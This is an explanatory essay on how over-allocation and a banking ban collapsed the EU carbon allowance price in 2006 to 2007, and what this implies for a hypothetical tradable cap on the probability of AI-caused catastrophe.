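# The EU carbon price collapse of 2006 to 2007 and what it implies for a cap on catastrophic AI risk

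## Cap-and-trade, and the idea of a cap on catastrophe probability

Cap-and-trade limits something harmful by fixing its total quantity and letting those who cause it trade the right to do so. A government sets the total (the cap), divides it into allowances, and requires every polluter to hand in one allowance for each unit it has emitted. Mehling and Gardiner (2026), in *Emissions Trading*, trace the idea to John Dales, who in 1968 proposed capping pollution, issuing tradable rights and letting the market set the price. They count 87 carbon taxes and trading systems in 2026, which together cover 29% of the world's emissions.

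The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is the largest cap-and-trade system by volume and value. In its first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more allowances than companies turned out to need, and the price fell from about €30 to a few cents. Cap-and-trade could in principle also limit other things, including the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. A cap on that chance might fail as the carbon cap did, or it might fail while the price stayed high, which would be harder to notice.

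### Two firms and one cap

The consultancy adelphi explains cap-and-trade with an example of two companies that each emit 5,000 tonnes of CO2. The government wants a 10% cut, so it sets a cap of 9,000 tonnes and gives each company 4,500 allowances. Company A can reduce emissions cheaply, so it cuts its own to 4,000 tonnes and sells its 500 spare allowances to company B, which continues to emit 5,000. Total emissions fall by the required 1,000 tonnes, with company A making the entire cut.

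To see how the price is set, suppose A's first tonne of cuts costs almost nothing and each further tonne costs two cents more than the last, so the 500th costs €10 and the 1,000th costs €20. Every tonne B cuts costs at least €50. If allowances traded at €15, A would cut 750 tonnes and have only 250 allowances to sell. B wants 500, so it would bid the price up. At €25, A would cut 1,250 tonnes and offer 750 allowances, more than B can use, and the price would drop. It settles at €20, the cost of the last cut needed to meet the cap.

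Both companies pay less with trading than under a rule that orders each to cut 500 tonnes. Under that rule, A would spend €2,500 and B €25,000. With trading, the cuts cost €10,000 in total, and B pays A €10,000 for allowances, which covers everything A spent. Trading saves less in real markets than in this example. Studies of the American sulphur dioxide market, which Mehling and Gardiner cite, estimate that trading saved 13 to 50% of what conventional regulation would have cost.

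Firms' emission cuts in response to the scheme are called abatement. The baseline is the estimate of past emissions from which the government calculated its cap, 10,000 tonnes in this example. The business-as-usual level is what the companies would emit this year without the scheme, which nobody can observe because the scheme exists. The baseline and the business-as-usual level are the same in adelphi's example, but they can differ. If each company had told the government that it emitted 6,000 tonnes when it really emitted 5,000, a 10% cut from the inflated baseline of 12,000 tonnes would give a slack cap of 10,800 tonnes, which the companies could meet without cutting emissions. A cap is binding only if it is below the business-as-usual level, so that someone has to cut emissions.

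### When an allowance has a price

Under the slack cap of 10,800 tonnes, both companies have allowances to sell and neither needs to buy, so the price is zero and A loses its reason to make even the cheap cuts. An allowance therefore has a positive price only if people in the market think the cap will or might be below business-as-usual emissions.

The "might" is important, because companies trade before they know how the period will end. Beat Hintermann's *Pricing emission permits in the absence of abatement* isolates this effect by supposing that firms cannot cut at all. Emissions go up and down with the weather and the demand for electricity, and a firm that ends the period short of allowances pays a penalty. An allowance is then a kind of bet. When the period closes it is worth the penalty if total emissions have exceeded the cap, and nothing if they have not. Before that its price is

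price = expected penalty × probability that emissions exceed the cap.

The fine in the EU's first phase was €40 per tonne, so with a one-in-four chance of a shortage, an allowance would be worth €10. (The true penalty was higher, since a firm also had to hand over the missing allowance the following year.) Hintermann acknowledges that the model is an extreme case. The textbook market of the two companies is the opposite extreme, where firms control their emissions completely and only the cost of cutting them matters. Hintermann places the EU's first phase somewhere between the two.

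Either way, the price reflects how scarce traders expect allowances to be. It doesn't measure how much damage a tonne of emissions does. It can also stay well above zero during a period that ends with surplus allowances, until traders learn of the surplus.

If firms can bank allowances, which means keeping unused ones for a later period, a spare allowance has value even under a slack cap, provided that firms expect a later cap to bind. Without banking, any allowances left at the end of the period are worthless.

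### The EU system

The EU ETS began on 1 January 2005. It then covered carbon dioxide from some 12,000 power stations, factories and other large combustion plants in 25 countries, about half of the EU's CO2 emissions (Ellerman and Joskow 2008, *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*). One allowance gives the right to emit one tonne. Each year, operators report their emissions, outside verifiers check the reports, and the operators surrender matching allowances. The International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet, *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, divides the system's history into four phases: 2005 to 2007, 2008 to 2012, 2013 to 2020, and 2021 to 2030. The European Commission describes the first phase as a pilot for "learning by doing". Allowances from that phase expired when it ended, and operators have been able to bank allowances from one phase to the next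 only since 2008. Airlines joined in 2012 and shipping in 2024, and the system now covers roughly 35% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The average auction price in 2025 was €73.43. The Commission calculates that emissions from the covered sectors have more than halved since 2005, though the scheme is not the only cause. In July 2026 the Commission proposed lowering the cap more slowly after 2030, which member states and the European Parliament have to negotiate (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*).

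### The same device for AI risk

No market in AI catastrophe risk exists, so a design for one has to be modeled on the carbon market. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented.

A regulator would first define a catastrophe, perhaps as an event that kills more than a stated number of people. It would then set a catastrophe-probability cap, which limits the sum of the estimated probabilities that each covered AI model will cause a catastrophe in a given period. If the cap for one year were one in a thousand, the regulator would divide it into 1,000 risk permits, each allowing its holder to add one in a million to the total. An assessor would estimate the probability that each model will cause a catastrophe during the year, and the developer would need enough permits to cover that estimate. A model with an estimate of 0.02% would need 200. Adding the estimates closely approximates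 the chance of at least one catastrophe when the probabilities are this small. For ten independent models at 0.01% each, the sum is 0.1% and the exact chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 0.09996%.

Trade would work as it does for carbon. Two developers might each hold 500 permits and have a model that the assessor gives a 600 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The first can lower its figure cheaply, for instance by restricting access to the model or monitoring its use more closely. It gets down to 400 and sells its 100 spare permits to the second, which leaves its model at 600. The two figures now add up to 1,000 in a million, as the cap requires, and the permit price settles at the cost of the last reduction needed to meet the cap.

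The condition for a positive price also carries over, but it applies to estimated probabilities. Risk permits are worth something only if developers expect these estimates to add up to more than the cap, or think they might. If the assessor's estimates for all the models total 800 in a million without any extra safety work, which is below the cap, the permits are worthless, even if the true probability is ten times higher.

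Carbon caps also rely on estimates. Ellerman and Joskow point out that plants in the EU system generally do not measure their CO2 directly but calculate it, mostly from the fuel they burn and a standard emission factor for that fuel. The fuel can be weighed and an auditor can check the invoices, but an AI developer has no similar evidence to show for a catastrophe probability of 0.02%.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests one source for the figures, though for a different purpose. Trout proposes a compulsory program in which governments indemnify AI developers against catastrophes and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards an answer when it proves more common than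 the respondents collectively predicted. A permit regulator could run the same survey, but some respondents would be companies that have to buy more permits when the estimates rise.

Other published work contains parts of this design without the market. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities, with more going, for example, to coding skills that could also help an attacker. It ties the budget to things people can check. In its fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, triggers a set level of security meant to keep the yearly risk of a certain amount of economic damage below 1%. The budget applies within one company. *CENTRY* (2026) sets a budget for a single AI system and counts the risks from its data, hardware and models against it. Unused budget in one component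 can mask an overrun in another, so meeting the total does not prove that each part is within its limit. A tradable cap is designed to allow this kind of offsetting. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), the closest in name, would cap the computing used to run AI models and does not address catastrophe.

### Risk Contracts

An early version of the idea that included trading appeared around 2016 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Risk Contracts* took about 35 minutes to write, going by its time stamps, and its title labels the idea "crackpot". The post proposes freely traded contracts for risks to humanity and explicitly compares them to CO2 permits. The contracts would keep the world's total risk below an agreed limit as long as everyone followed the rules.

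The sample rules give each participant a starting budget, for instance a five-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world. For every action, the participant subtracts the probability that the action destroys the world, and the budget must never fall below zero. A breach of the rules counts as heavily as destroying the world. Participants can transfer budget to someone else, but they must first subtract from their own budget the probability that the recipient will break the terms, and must refuse the transfer if they have too little budget left to do so. The carbon market has no such rule, and a seller of allowances need not consider what the buyer does next.

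The rules also apply to an AI that builds further AIs, each of which needs a share of its maker's budget. The author worked out roughly how much safety work this would take. If the chain may go on forever, the shares have to shrink by a constant factor at each step, or they would eventually add up to more than the original budget. Suppose each share is half the previous one, and one unit of safety work halves the risk from a new AI. The first AI in the chain then needs one unit of work, the second two and the tenth ten, for a total of 55 units. In general, the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

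One commenter objected to the carbon comparison because CO2 is easy to measure and its effects are roughly linear for any one participant, while neither seemed true of perceived risk. The commenter thought it nearly hopeless to measure the probability of world destruction to within one in a trillion, especially if most of the danger comes from conflict, because someone would have to work out whether threatening an opponent makes the end of the world more or less likely. The commenter also asked how the size of the budget would be set. The author proposed 10^-15 for each person alive in 2016, or about seven in a million for humanity as a whole, and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. Setting the budget is arguably a smaller problem than measuring the risk, since carbon caps are political choices too.

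On measurement, the author replied that a scheme needs only upper bounds on risk. If engineers know how much each safeguard reduces a risk, they can calculate how many safeguards will keep it under the limit. The author believed that rocket designers decide how many copies of a critical component to install in much the same way. Another participant countered with the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its own calculations had shown little risk. On this view, people who price risk with a model take less of the risk the model covers and often more of the risk it leaves out.

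The author's reply holds for some risks. An engineer can run a component thousands of times, count the failures and put a defensible ceiling on the failure rate, but nobody can do that with catastrophes. A ceiling on the probability that an AI model causes one has to rest on an argument about how the model could go wrong, and it is only as good as the list of failures people have thought of. Someone in the thread suggested that reinsurers, who have to hedge against surprises, might be able to price some of what the risk models miss, but reinsurers would still need a way to measure it.

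## How the allowances for 2005 to 2007 were set

When the EU passed its Emissions Trading Directive in October 2003, almost no government had reliable CO2 figures for the individual factories and power stations that the law covered, even though CO2 is easier to measure than catastrophe risk.

Governments had to give each plant its own number of allowances, but their national emissions inventories didn't show how much each plant emitted, because statisticians had compiled them from total fuel use. *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006), which compares how ten member states set allowances, calls the lack of plant data perhaps the biggest problem of the whole process. Even Germany and Sweden, with their long histories of environmental regulation, had this problem. Where older plant records existed, they could differ by up to 20% from what companies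 now submitted. Only Denmark was well prepared, because it already ran its own CO2 trading scheme.

Governments had little time to fill the gap. Each had to send the European Commission a National Allocation Plan setting out how many allowances it would issue for the three years and to whom. The deadline was 31 March 2004, less than six months after the Directive took effect (Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis 2008, *The European Carbon Market in Action*). According to Ellerman and Joskow, only five plans arrived on time, and the Commission approved the last country's plan, Greece's, in June 2005, nearly six months after trading had begun. The size threshold made the work harder because it was low enough to bring in thousands of small sites. In the UK, 80% of the sites produced only 6% of the emissions, but officials needed figures for all of them.

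### Collecting the baselines

Most governments also lacked the legal power to demand the data, so they had to ask companies to volunteer it. The companies cooperated readily, since a plant that sent no figures would get no allowances. Governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances, and they set aside only 0.13% for auction. A company that reported higher past emissions could therefore claim more free allowances, which were valuable. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, conclude that companies had an incentive to resolve uncertainties in favor of higher emissions. A company could do this without lying, for example by picking the higher of two plausible estimates when its fuel records for one boiler were incomplete.

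Officials then had to decide which years to average. Germany wanted to use 1990, the reference year for most national targets under the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 climate treaty). That would have rewarded companies that had cut their emissions early, but nobody could reconstruct plant emissions for 1990. Most states instead averaged the last two to six years up to 2003, and several added exceptions. The UK averaged six years but let companies drop a year with unrepresentatively low emissions. Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic let a plant use its most recent emissions if these were above its average. Hungary negotiated a figure with each large emitter.

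The exceptions sensibly protected plants that would otherwise have received too few allowances, such as one that had stood idle for half of one year. But they only raise baselines. In an invented example, one plant emitted 80,000, 100,000 and then 120,000 tonnes in three successive years, while another emitted 120,000, 100,000 and then 80,000. Together they emitted 200,000 tonnes every year. If each may use either its average or its latest year, the growing plant will claim 120,000 tonnes and the shrinking one 100,000. The combined baseline is then 10% too high, even though both companies reported truthfully.

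Many governments set the national total first and then used the baselines to divide it up, so a high baseline for one plant did not automatically raise the total. But the total depended on a forecast that started from the same data as the baselines.

### From baselines to a cap

According to Ellerman and Joskow, the Commission advised each state to set its total at the lower of two figures, the emissions it expected from the covered plants in 2005 to 2007 and a level consistent with reaching its Kyoto target later. No existing model covered exactly the plants in the trading system, so forecasters estimated expected emissions by adapting the models they had and calibrating them to the hastily collected baselines. Errors in the baselines therefore carried over into the forecasts.

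Most governments then divided the total among sectors. Industry generally got as many allowances as officials thought it would need, and power stations got the rest, so they absorbed any expected shortage. Governments reasoned that power companies faced no competition from outside the EU and could cut emissions fairly cheaply by burning gas instead of coal. Cement, steel and paper each needed a separate forecast because they were likely to grow at different rates, and producers within each industry argued that their products were different too. The British plan grew from 14 sectors to 52. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) reports that sectors other than power and heat received on average 11% more allowances than they used in 2005 and 2006, although some of that gap may be abatement.

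Every state also set aside part of its national total as a reserve of free allowances for new plants, because it feared that investors would otherwise build elsewhere. Among the ten countries that Buchner and colleagues examined, the reserves ranged from 0.5% of the total in Germany and Poland to 6.5% in the UK and Italy. If too few new plants appeared, most states intended to sell the leftover allowances, while Germany and Spain planned to cancel them.

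The EU's cap was the sum of the amounts that 25 governments proposed and the Commission accepted, rather than a total set for the EU as a whole. It came to about 2.2 billion allowances a year.

### Poland's plan

Poland's plan shows how much freedom these steps left. Poland emitted 317.8 million tonnes of CO2 in 2001, the last year for which it had an inventory. The Polish Ministry of the Environment's *National Allocation Plan for CO2 Emission Allowances* (2004) forecast that national emissions would reach 363.4 million tonnes in 2005 and 394.4 million in 2010, with the economy growing by about 4.5% a year.

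The ministry's consultants estimated how much each sector's output would grow between 2001 and the trading period, and assumed that emissions per unit of output would mostly stay about the same. They expected emissions to rise by 18% at power plants, 32% in iron and steel, and 38% in cement. Part of the expected rise was recovery from a bad year, since cement and lime production had dropped by more than 20% since 1999. Sugar factories got the highest growth rate, 39%, because bad weather had hurt production in 2001. They also got a "safety margin" of 13.6% so that they would not have to buy allowances if the weather was bad again.

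The ministry based the national total on a higher path than this forecast, one that would bring emissions up to Poland's Kyoto limit of 448 million tonnes by 2008 to 2012. That path averaged 420.9 million tonnes a year for 2005 to 2007. Plants in the trading system accounted for 68% of national emissions, so the ministry proposed 286.2 million allowances a year. Its forecast for 2006 works out at about 370 million tonnes, and 68% of that would have been 251 million. By this calculation, the plan contained about 35 million more allowances a year than the forecast justified, even if the forecast was right.

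Polish CO2 emissions had fallen by a third since 1988 as the economy changed, which left the country about 30% below its Kyoto limit. The ministry openly argued that Poland could therefore give every plant as many allowances as it needed without breaking any commitment. It also argued that the trading system should not hold back a country whose GDP per head was 46% of the EU average.

In March 2005 the Commission cut Poland's plan by 141.3 million allowances over the three years, to 717.3 million, or 239.1 million a year, saying the original total exceeded projected emissions (edie's *Commission conditionally accepts Polish NAP*). Polish officials put the cost at $2.05 billion and talked of leaving the trading system, according to a US embassy cable from Warsaw (Scoop's *Brussels Cuts Two Billion Dollars Worth of Co2*). Krzysztof Oledrzynski, who headed the country's emissions center, called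 the decision "nonsense" because it would push emissions below their actual 2004 level. He expected Polish companies to become buyers. But the covered plants emitted about 203 million tonnes in 2005, so even the reduced total was well above what they needed.

Other Eastern European countries had similar difficulties. Missing plant records were a problem almost everywhere in the EU, but in the east even good records would have been a poor guide to the future, because the economies were still changing from central planning to markets. Forecasters had to guess which heavy industries would recover and which would keep shrinking. The new member states also joined only in May 2004, after the deadline for the first plans, and the Polish ministry complained that the rules had been written for the older members. The two-part test for the national total was also weaker there, because most of these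 countries were so far below their Kyoto limits that the total depended on the forecast alone.

### Why the totals were too high

Four different things could make a national total wrong, and better data would not have fixed all of them.

Random error is the most innocent explanation. Ellerman and Joskow estimate that weather, economic growth and other factors can move business-as-usual emissions by 5 to 10%, whereas the 25 plans together aimed to cut emissions by one or two percentage points at most. An honest government could easily have set a slack cap, but it was just as likely to set one that was tighter than intended. Across 25 countries some of these errors would cancel out, so random error alone gives no reason to expect generous totals.

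Nearly every company gained from submitting a higher figure, which biased the data upward, and errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel out. It is hard to say how large the bias was. Ellerman and Buchner think the incentive clearly existed but warn against exaggerating its effect.

Optimistic growth forecasts could produce a surplus even when baselines were accurate. The Commission thought that France had based its plan on exaggerated forecasts of emissions growth and asked for a further cut of 4.5 million tonnes, the environmental news service edie reported. Optimism is difficult to tell from gaming here, because a government that assumes strong growth may believe in it, and nobody could prove in 2004 that the economy of 2007 would be smaller than forecast. Still, Buchner and colleagues argue that forecasts did some good, because they moved the debate to assumptions that outsiders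 could examine. Forecasts also limited companies' requests. Each company wanted enough allowances for a good year, but the plants in a sector rarely all have their best year at once, so a reasonable forecast for the sector is lower than the sum of those requests.

The last cause would have remained even with perfect data and forecasts. Each government wanted to avoid burdening its own industry, which made setting the cap a collective-action problem, in which choices that suit each government separately lead to a result that none intended.

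A simplified case with invented numbers shows how. Suppose 25 equal states each expect business-as-usual emissions of 100 million tonnes and have each agreed to issue 98.5 million allowances. Companies across the EU then have to cut 37.5 million tonnes. If one state issues 5 million extra allowances and the price is €10, its companies gain assets worth about €50 million. The EU as a whole still has to cut 32.5 million tonnes, so the price falls somewhat but stays above zero. Every other state can make the same calculation. Once eight of them have issued 5 million extra, allowances exceed expected emissions and the price falls toward zero. A state that holds back while the others do this does not prevent it, and as long as the price is positive, its companies have to buy more allowances from companies abroad.

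Kyoto targets should have worked against this temptation, since a country that let its power stations and factories emit more would have to cut more elsewhere. But the targets applied only from 2008, after the first phase of the trading system had ended, so extra emissions during that phase did not count against any government's target.

The totals that governments chose fit this account. In the ten countries that Buchner and colleagues studied, Kyoto targets ranged from 26% below recent national emissions in Denmark to about 40% above them in Poland and Hungary. If the targets had guided the plans, the totals should have varied almost as much. But nine of the ten countries issued allowances for roughly 100% to 113% of their plants' recent emissions. Denmark, which had the toughest target, issued more than its plants had recently emitted. The embassy cable from Warsaw is more direct evidence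 of motive. In it, an official at the environment ministry admitted that the ministry had expected the new member states to make money by selling allowances to the older ones.

The UK was the exception, with a total about 10% below recent emissions. Even there, the government tried to raise the total after submitting its plan. The Commission refused to consider the change, and an EU court ruled that the Commission should have considered it (Climate Change Laws of the World's *United Kingdom v Commission of the European Communities* (2005)). The UK total nevertheless stayed at 736 million allowances for the three years.

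### The checks and what they caught

Ellerman and Buchner report that officials checked companies' submissions for internal inconsistencies and compared them with other information where they had it. These checks would have caught gross exaggeration but were less useful against small upward adjustments, because the older records were themselves unreliable.

Companies also had reason to watch each other. Once a government had fixed the total, an extra allowance for one plant meant one fewer for another, and a cement maker could probably judge a competitor's claim better than any civil servant. But this check applied only to how the total was divided, not to its size. Before the government fixed the total, all the companies in the country gained from a higher one, and the trade associations that supplied much of the data also negotiated on their behalf. Environmental groups paid more attention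 to the total, but in some countries they were hardly involved. Ireland went furthest in keeping industry at a distance by giving the technical work to its independent environmental agency, though the government still decided the total.

That left the Commission, which could reject a plan and had to consider the whole market. Buchner and colleagues call it the "enforcer of scarcity", a role it had not quite expected. It demanded cuts in 14 of the 25 plans, totalling over 290 million allowances, or about 4% of what governments had proposed (Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading European Commission approves last allocation plan ending NAP*). Convery and colleagues give 290 million as an annual figure, but according to the Commission's announcement it covers all three years. Poland accounted for nearly half of the total. Italy lost another 23 million a year, after environmental groups had called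 its first plan a "joke" (Agence Europe's *Commission conditionally approves Italian allocation plan for greenhouse gas emissions trading*).

The Commission's cuts averaged almost 100 million allowances a year. Ellerman and Buchner estimate that about the same amount of over-allocation may have remained in 2005, so without the cuts the excess could have been twice as large.

But the Commission had no independent measurements either. It had to judge each plan largely from the figures and forecasts the government supplied, and it needed 25 governments to cooperate for the system to start. Polish negotiators complained that it sent no experts and never challenged the technical details of their plan, which they took as proof that the cut was political. They may have been partly right, but a political cut was arguably more useful than a technical one. An expert checking Poland's arithmetic would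 have found no error, since 68% of 420.9 is 286.2. The problem was the choice of path, and the Commission could object to that without a better model of the Polish economy.

The Commission also struck out provisions in 13 plans that would have let governments adjust companies' allowances after issuing them, because companies have less reason to cut emissions if they lose the allowances they save. It did let governments move allowances between plants as their data improved, but only within the approved total. When the first verified emissions data arrived in spring 2006, the allowances for the whole phase were already fixed.

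## How the carbon price fell to almost nothing

Trading began on 1 January 2005 at €8 a tonne according to Alberola and Chevallier (*European carbon prices and banking restrictions*, 2007), or around €7 according to Cooper (*Europe's Emissions Trading System*, 2010). Analysts had expected €8 to €12. The price reached €20 within five months and stayed at or above that level until April 2006, when it was around €30. On 21 April, the trade newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* ran a front-page guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

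The following Monday an allowance for immediate delivery closed at €29.20. On Tuesday the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants' 2005 emissions were 7% and 15% below the allowances they had received, and the price dropped by about 10%. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported similar surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday 28 April the price had fallen to €13.35, a drop of 54% in four days by Ellerman and Buchner's calculation.

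The price fell further to €11.50 on 2 May, but by 18 May allowances for delivery that December were back at €14.20, according to IEMA (2006), a British body for environmental professionals. The price then stayed near €15 until late September, when it began a long slide to close to zero by March 2007. Three months before the phase ended, allowances cost about 10 cents, according to *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase*, an editorial from the French research institute Ifri. The price averaged 72 cents in 2007, compared with €18.05 in 2006.

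### Why allowances had been expensive

In 2005 most analysts attributed the high carbon price to fuel prices and weather. Ellerman and Joskow list a cold late winter, a dry summer in southern Europe, and high oil and gas prices that made coal more attractive to power companies. A coal plant emits about 0.96 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant about 0.42, so companies that burn more coal in place of gas need more allowances.

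Traders tracked the switching price, the CO2 price above which a typical gas plant is cheaper to run than a typical coal plant. Switching to gas saves 0.54 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so if the fuel for a megawatt-hour costs €20 more with gas than with coal, the switching price is 20 ÷ 0.54, or €37 a tonne. The actual switching price was always above the allowance price in this period, so many traders thought allowances were still too cheap.

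This explanation has weak statistical support. If the cost of switching had set the price, the two should have moved together, and researchers have found little sign that they did. Hintermann's *Pricing emission permits in the absence of abatement* reviews the early studies. In one that covered 2005, the switching price had no significant effect and the oil price had the strongest effect, even though European power stations burn very little oil. Hintermann's own earlier work found no correlation between the allowance price before the crash and the factors that should determine the cost of cutting emissions. Ifri also found no convincing explanation for the early prices.

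Ellerman and Joskow later added another cause, which was that many companies with allowances to sell were not yet trading. Western European power companies had to buy because they faced most of the expected shortage. They also sold electricity well in advance and bought allowances to cover those sales. The companies with spare allowances were under less pressure to trade. Many were small manufacturers with little interest in trading. Many others were in Eastern Europe and could not deliver allowances until their country had a working registry, the electronic system that records who owns them. Only Denmark had one on the day trading began. Poland's plants had the largest surplus of any country in 2005, about 30 million allowances, but its registry did not open until around the middle of 2006.

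The records of Drax, Britain's largest coal-fired power station, fit this account. Drax was 6.2 million allowances short in 2005 and covered 28% of the gap with allowances from the new member states. In 2006 it was 8 million short and covered 45% of the gap that way. Another British coal plant, Ferrybridge, covered its entire 2005 shortage with British allowances. It had probably borrowed them from its own 2006 allocation, since plants received each year's allowances two months before they had to hand in allowances for the previous year's emissions. It then bought replacements abroad, mostly after the price had fallen.

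Two plants are too few to show how much the missing sellers added to the price, and Ellerman and Joskow do not estimate it. But their explanation, unlike fuel prices, accounts for how allowances could cost €20 to €30 for almost a year despite a surplus. Hintermann points out that if all the companies with a surplus had offered it for sale, the price would have reflected what they knew about their own emissions.

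### What traders learned in April 2006

The number of allowances had been public since mid-2005, when the Commission approved the last national plan, and it did not change in April 2006. Ellerman and Buchner write that everyone watching the market knew the cap was not very demanding.

Nobody knew the plants' total emissions. Each company knew only its own, and there were no verified figures for earlier years, as the European Commission noted in *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006). For the first sixteen months, traders therefore knew the cap but had to guess how emissions compared with it.

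This may be why the first announcements had such a large effect. The Dutch and Czech surpluses together came to about 21 million allowances, or 1% of what plants across the EU had received for the year. Traders were presumably reacting to the prospect of surpluses in other countries. Nearly all governments had relied on similar company data and growth forecasts, so surpluses in two countries made surpluses elsewhere more likely.

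The Commission released the figures for the whole EU on 15 May. Emissions in 2005 had been about 80 million tonnes, or 4%, below the allowances that plants had received for that year, even though British plants alone were 36 million tonnes short. The 4% error, which would be minor in most forecasts, was larger than the cuts the national plans had aimed for, so it turned an expected shortage into a surplus.

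The price of sulphur dioxide allowances in the United States had also fallen after emissions data came out. Forecasters expected a price of about $250 a ton, but trading started at about $130, and after the first two quarterly emissions reports in 1995 the price fell to $70 by early 1996. Ellerman and Joskow attribute the faster fall in Europe partly to annual reporting. Almost half of the three-year phase had passed before traders saw any emissions data, which left little time for a cold winter or a rise in gas prices to use up the surplus. When the Commission published the 2006 emissions data a year later, the price did not react.

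Ellerman and Buchner offer two explanations for why traders had guessed wrong. Traders may have overestimated business-as-usual emissions by putting too much weight on economic growth, bad weather and expensive gas, or they may have underestimated how much companies would cut emissions once CO2 had a price.

The price would have fallen whether traders had overestimated business-as-usual emissions or underestimated how much companies would cut. In an invented example with a cap of 100 tonnes, traders expect business-as-usual emissions of 104 tonnes and cuts of 2, which leaves a shortage of 2. Verified emissions then turn out to be 96. Perhaps business-as-usual emissions were only 98 and companies cut 2 tonnes as expected, in which case the cap was always higher than what they would have emitted anyway. Or business-as-usual emissions were 104 and companies cut 8, in which case the scheme worked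 much better than anyone expected.

Ellerman and Buchner consider it "a distinct possibility" that abatement was underestimated. They argue that every American trading scheme has produced unexpected emissions cuts, because analysts think of abatement as large, engineered equipment and overlook the many small adjustments plant managers make. Hintermann gives reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale in Europe. Many power companies had long-term fuel contracts and could hardly resell the fuel, so they had little room to switch fuels. Most governments also used 2005 emissions to decide how many free allowances to give out from 2008, so a company that cut its emissions early risked a smaller allocation later. Researchers cannot settle the matter from the price record, so they have had to estimate abatement from data on output and emissions.

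### Why spare allowances became worthless

With banking, the spare allowances would have kept most of their value despite the surplus, because traders expected the next cap to be tighter.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), the law that set up the system, required member states to cancel unused first-phase allowances four months into 2008 but let each state decide whether to give the holders new ones in exchange. A state could also restrict the exchange to companies that had reduced emissions on its own territory. For later phases, the same article required states to replace the allowances they cancelled.

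By the start of 2005, every government except those of France and Poland had decided against letting companies carry allowances over into the second phase. The main reason was the Kyoto Protocol, whose targets applied from 2008. If a company saved an allowance in 2007 and used it in 2008, the extra tonne would count against its country's target, and the government would have to cut another tonne elsewhere, for instance in transport or housing. Governments also had to draw up their second-phase plans in 2006, before they could know how many allowances companies would carry over. France and Poland later changed their minds, and the Commission confirmed the ban in its final decision on 26 March 2007.

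Alberola and Chevallier tested whether these reversals affected the price by checking how it moved around official announcements on the subject. They found a significant effect for France, and a later version of the paper, *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (2009), reports one for Poland as well. With this method, other news from the same days can look like an effect of the announcements, and the price was already falling. But an effect is plausible, since an exchange in even one large country could have given some of the surplus a use after 2007.

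As the end of the phase approached, companies that had been holding spare allowances in case they needed them realized that they didn't. A low price was better than nothing, so they sold. Power companies were by then selling electricity for 2008, which first-phase allowances couldn't cover, so they bought fewer. Registries in Eastern Europe had also opened, so sellers there could finally deliver their allowances.

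The price of allowances for the second phase shows how much difference the ban made. Since September 2005, traders had been able to buy contracts for allowances to be delivered in December 2008. The price of these contracts fell by a third after the April 2006 announcements, from slightly more than €30 to about €20, while first-phase allowances lost half their value. It fell because the new data also implied lower emissions after 2007, though governments could still set the second cap to match. By the autumn of 2007, an allowance to emit a tonne of CO2 that year cost about 10 cents, while one for the following year cost about €20.

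Ellerman and Joskow call the ban on banking allowances between phases one of the major design flaws of the first phase. With banking, traders would have bought the cheap allowances to use later, closing the gap between first-phase and second-phase prices, and companies would still have had a reason to cut emissions in 2007. But the ban also confined the effects of over-allocation to the trial phase. By Hintermann's count, plants received 168 million more allowances over the three years than they used. Carried forward, that surplus would have allowed about 34 million tonnes of extra emissions in each of the five Kyoto years. Because the first phase was a trial, governments had a reasonable case for accepting a near-zero price in 2007, although they later chose to allow banking between phases.

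### Reading a probability from the price

Without banking, a first-phase allowance was the kind of bet that Hintermann's model describes. Companies could borrow from the next year's allocation until 2007, so the bet was on emissions over all three years together. The cost of a shortage was the €40 fine plus the price of the 2008 allowance that a company would still owe. Alberola and Chevallier use this to estimate how likely traders thought a shortage was, with a ratio they take from Ellerman and Parsons:

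probability of a shortage = price of a first-phase allowance ÷ (€40 + price of a 2008 allowance).

With a 2008 allowance price of €20, each missing allowance costs €60. The price of €29.20 on 24 April 2006 then implies a 49% chance of a shortage. The price of €13.35 four days later implies a 22% chance, and the price of €0.10 in autumn 2007 implies 0.2%.

The fine is certain because the EU directive fixed it. The €20 price assumed for a 2008 allowance is right for the days after the crash and for 2007, but too low for 24 April, when the 2008 contract cost slightly more than €30. Using €30 raises the cost of a missing allowance to €70 and lowers the implied probability of a shortage from 49% to 42%. On that calculation, about €4 of that week's €16 fall came from the lower cost of a shortage and the other €12 from its lower probability.

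The formula also assumes that companies can respond to a shortage only by paying. If they could instead cut enough emissions to close any likely gap at €15 a tonne, no allowance would be worth more than €15, and a price of €13.35 would mean that traders were 89% sure that cuts would be necessary. The same price can therefore reflect very different beliefs. The formula also ignores what companies will pay to avoid risk and assumes that everyone with allowances to sell is in the market. Many potential sellers were absent before the crash, so 42% is probably higher than the chance of a shortage that well-informed companies would have estimated. The figure for 2007 is more reliable, because at a price of 10 cents almost any reasonable cost of a shortage gives a probability close to zero.

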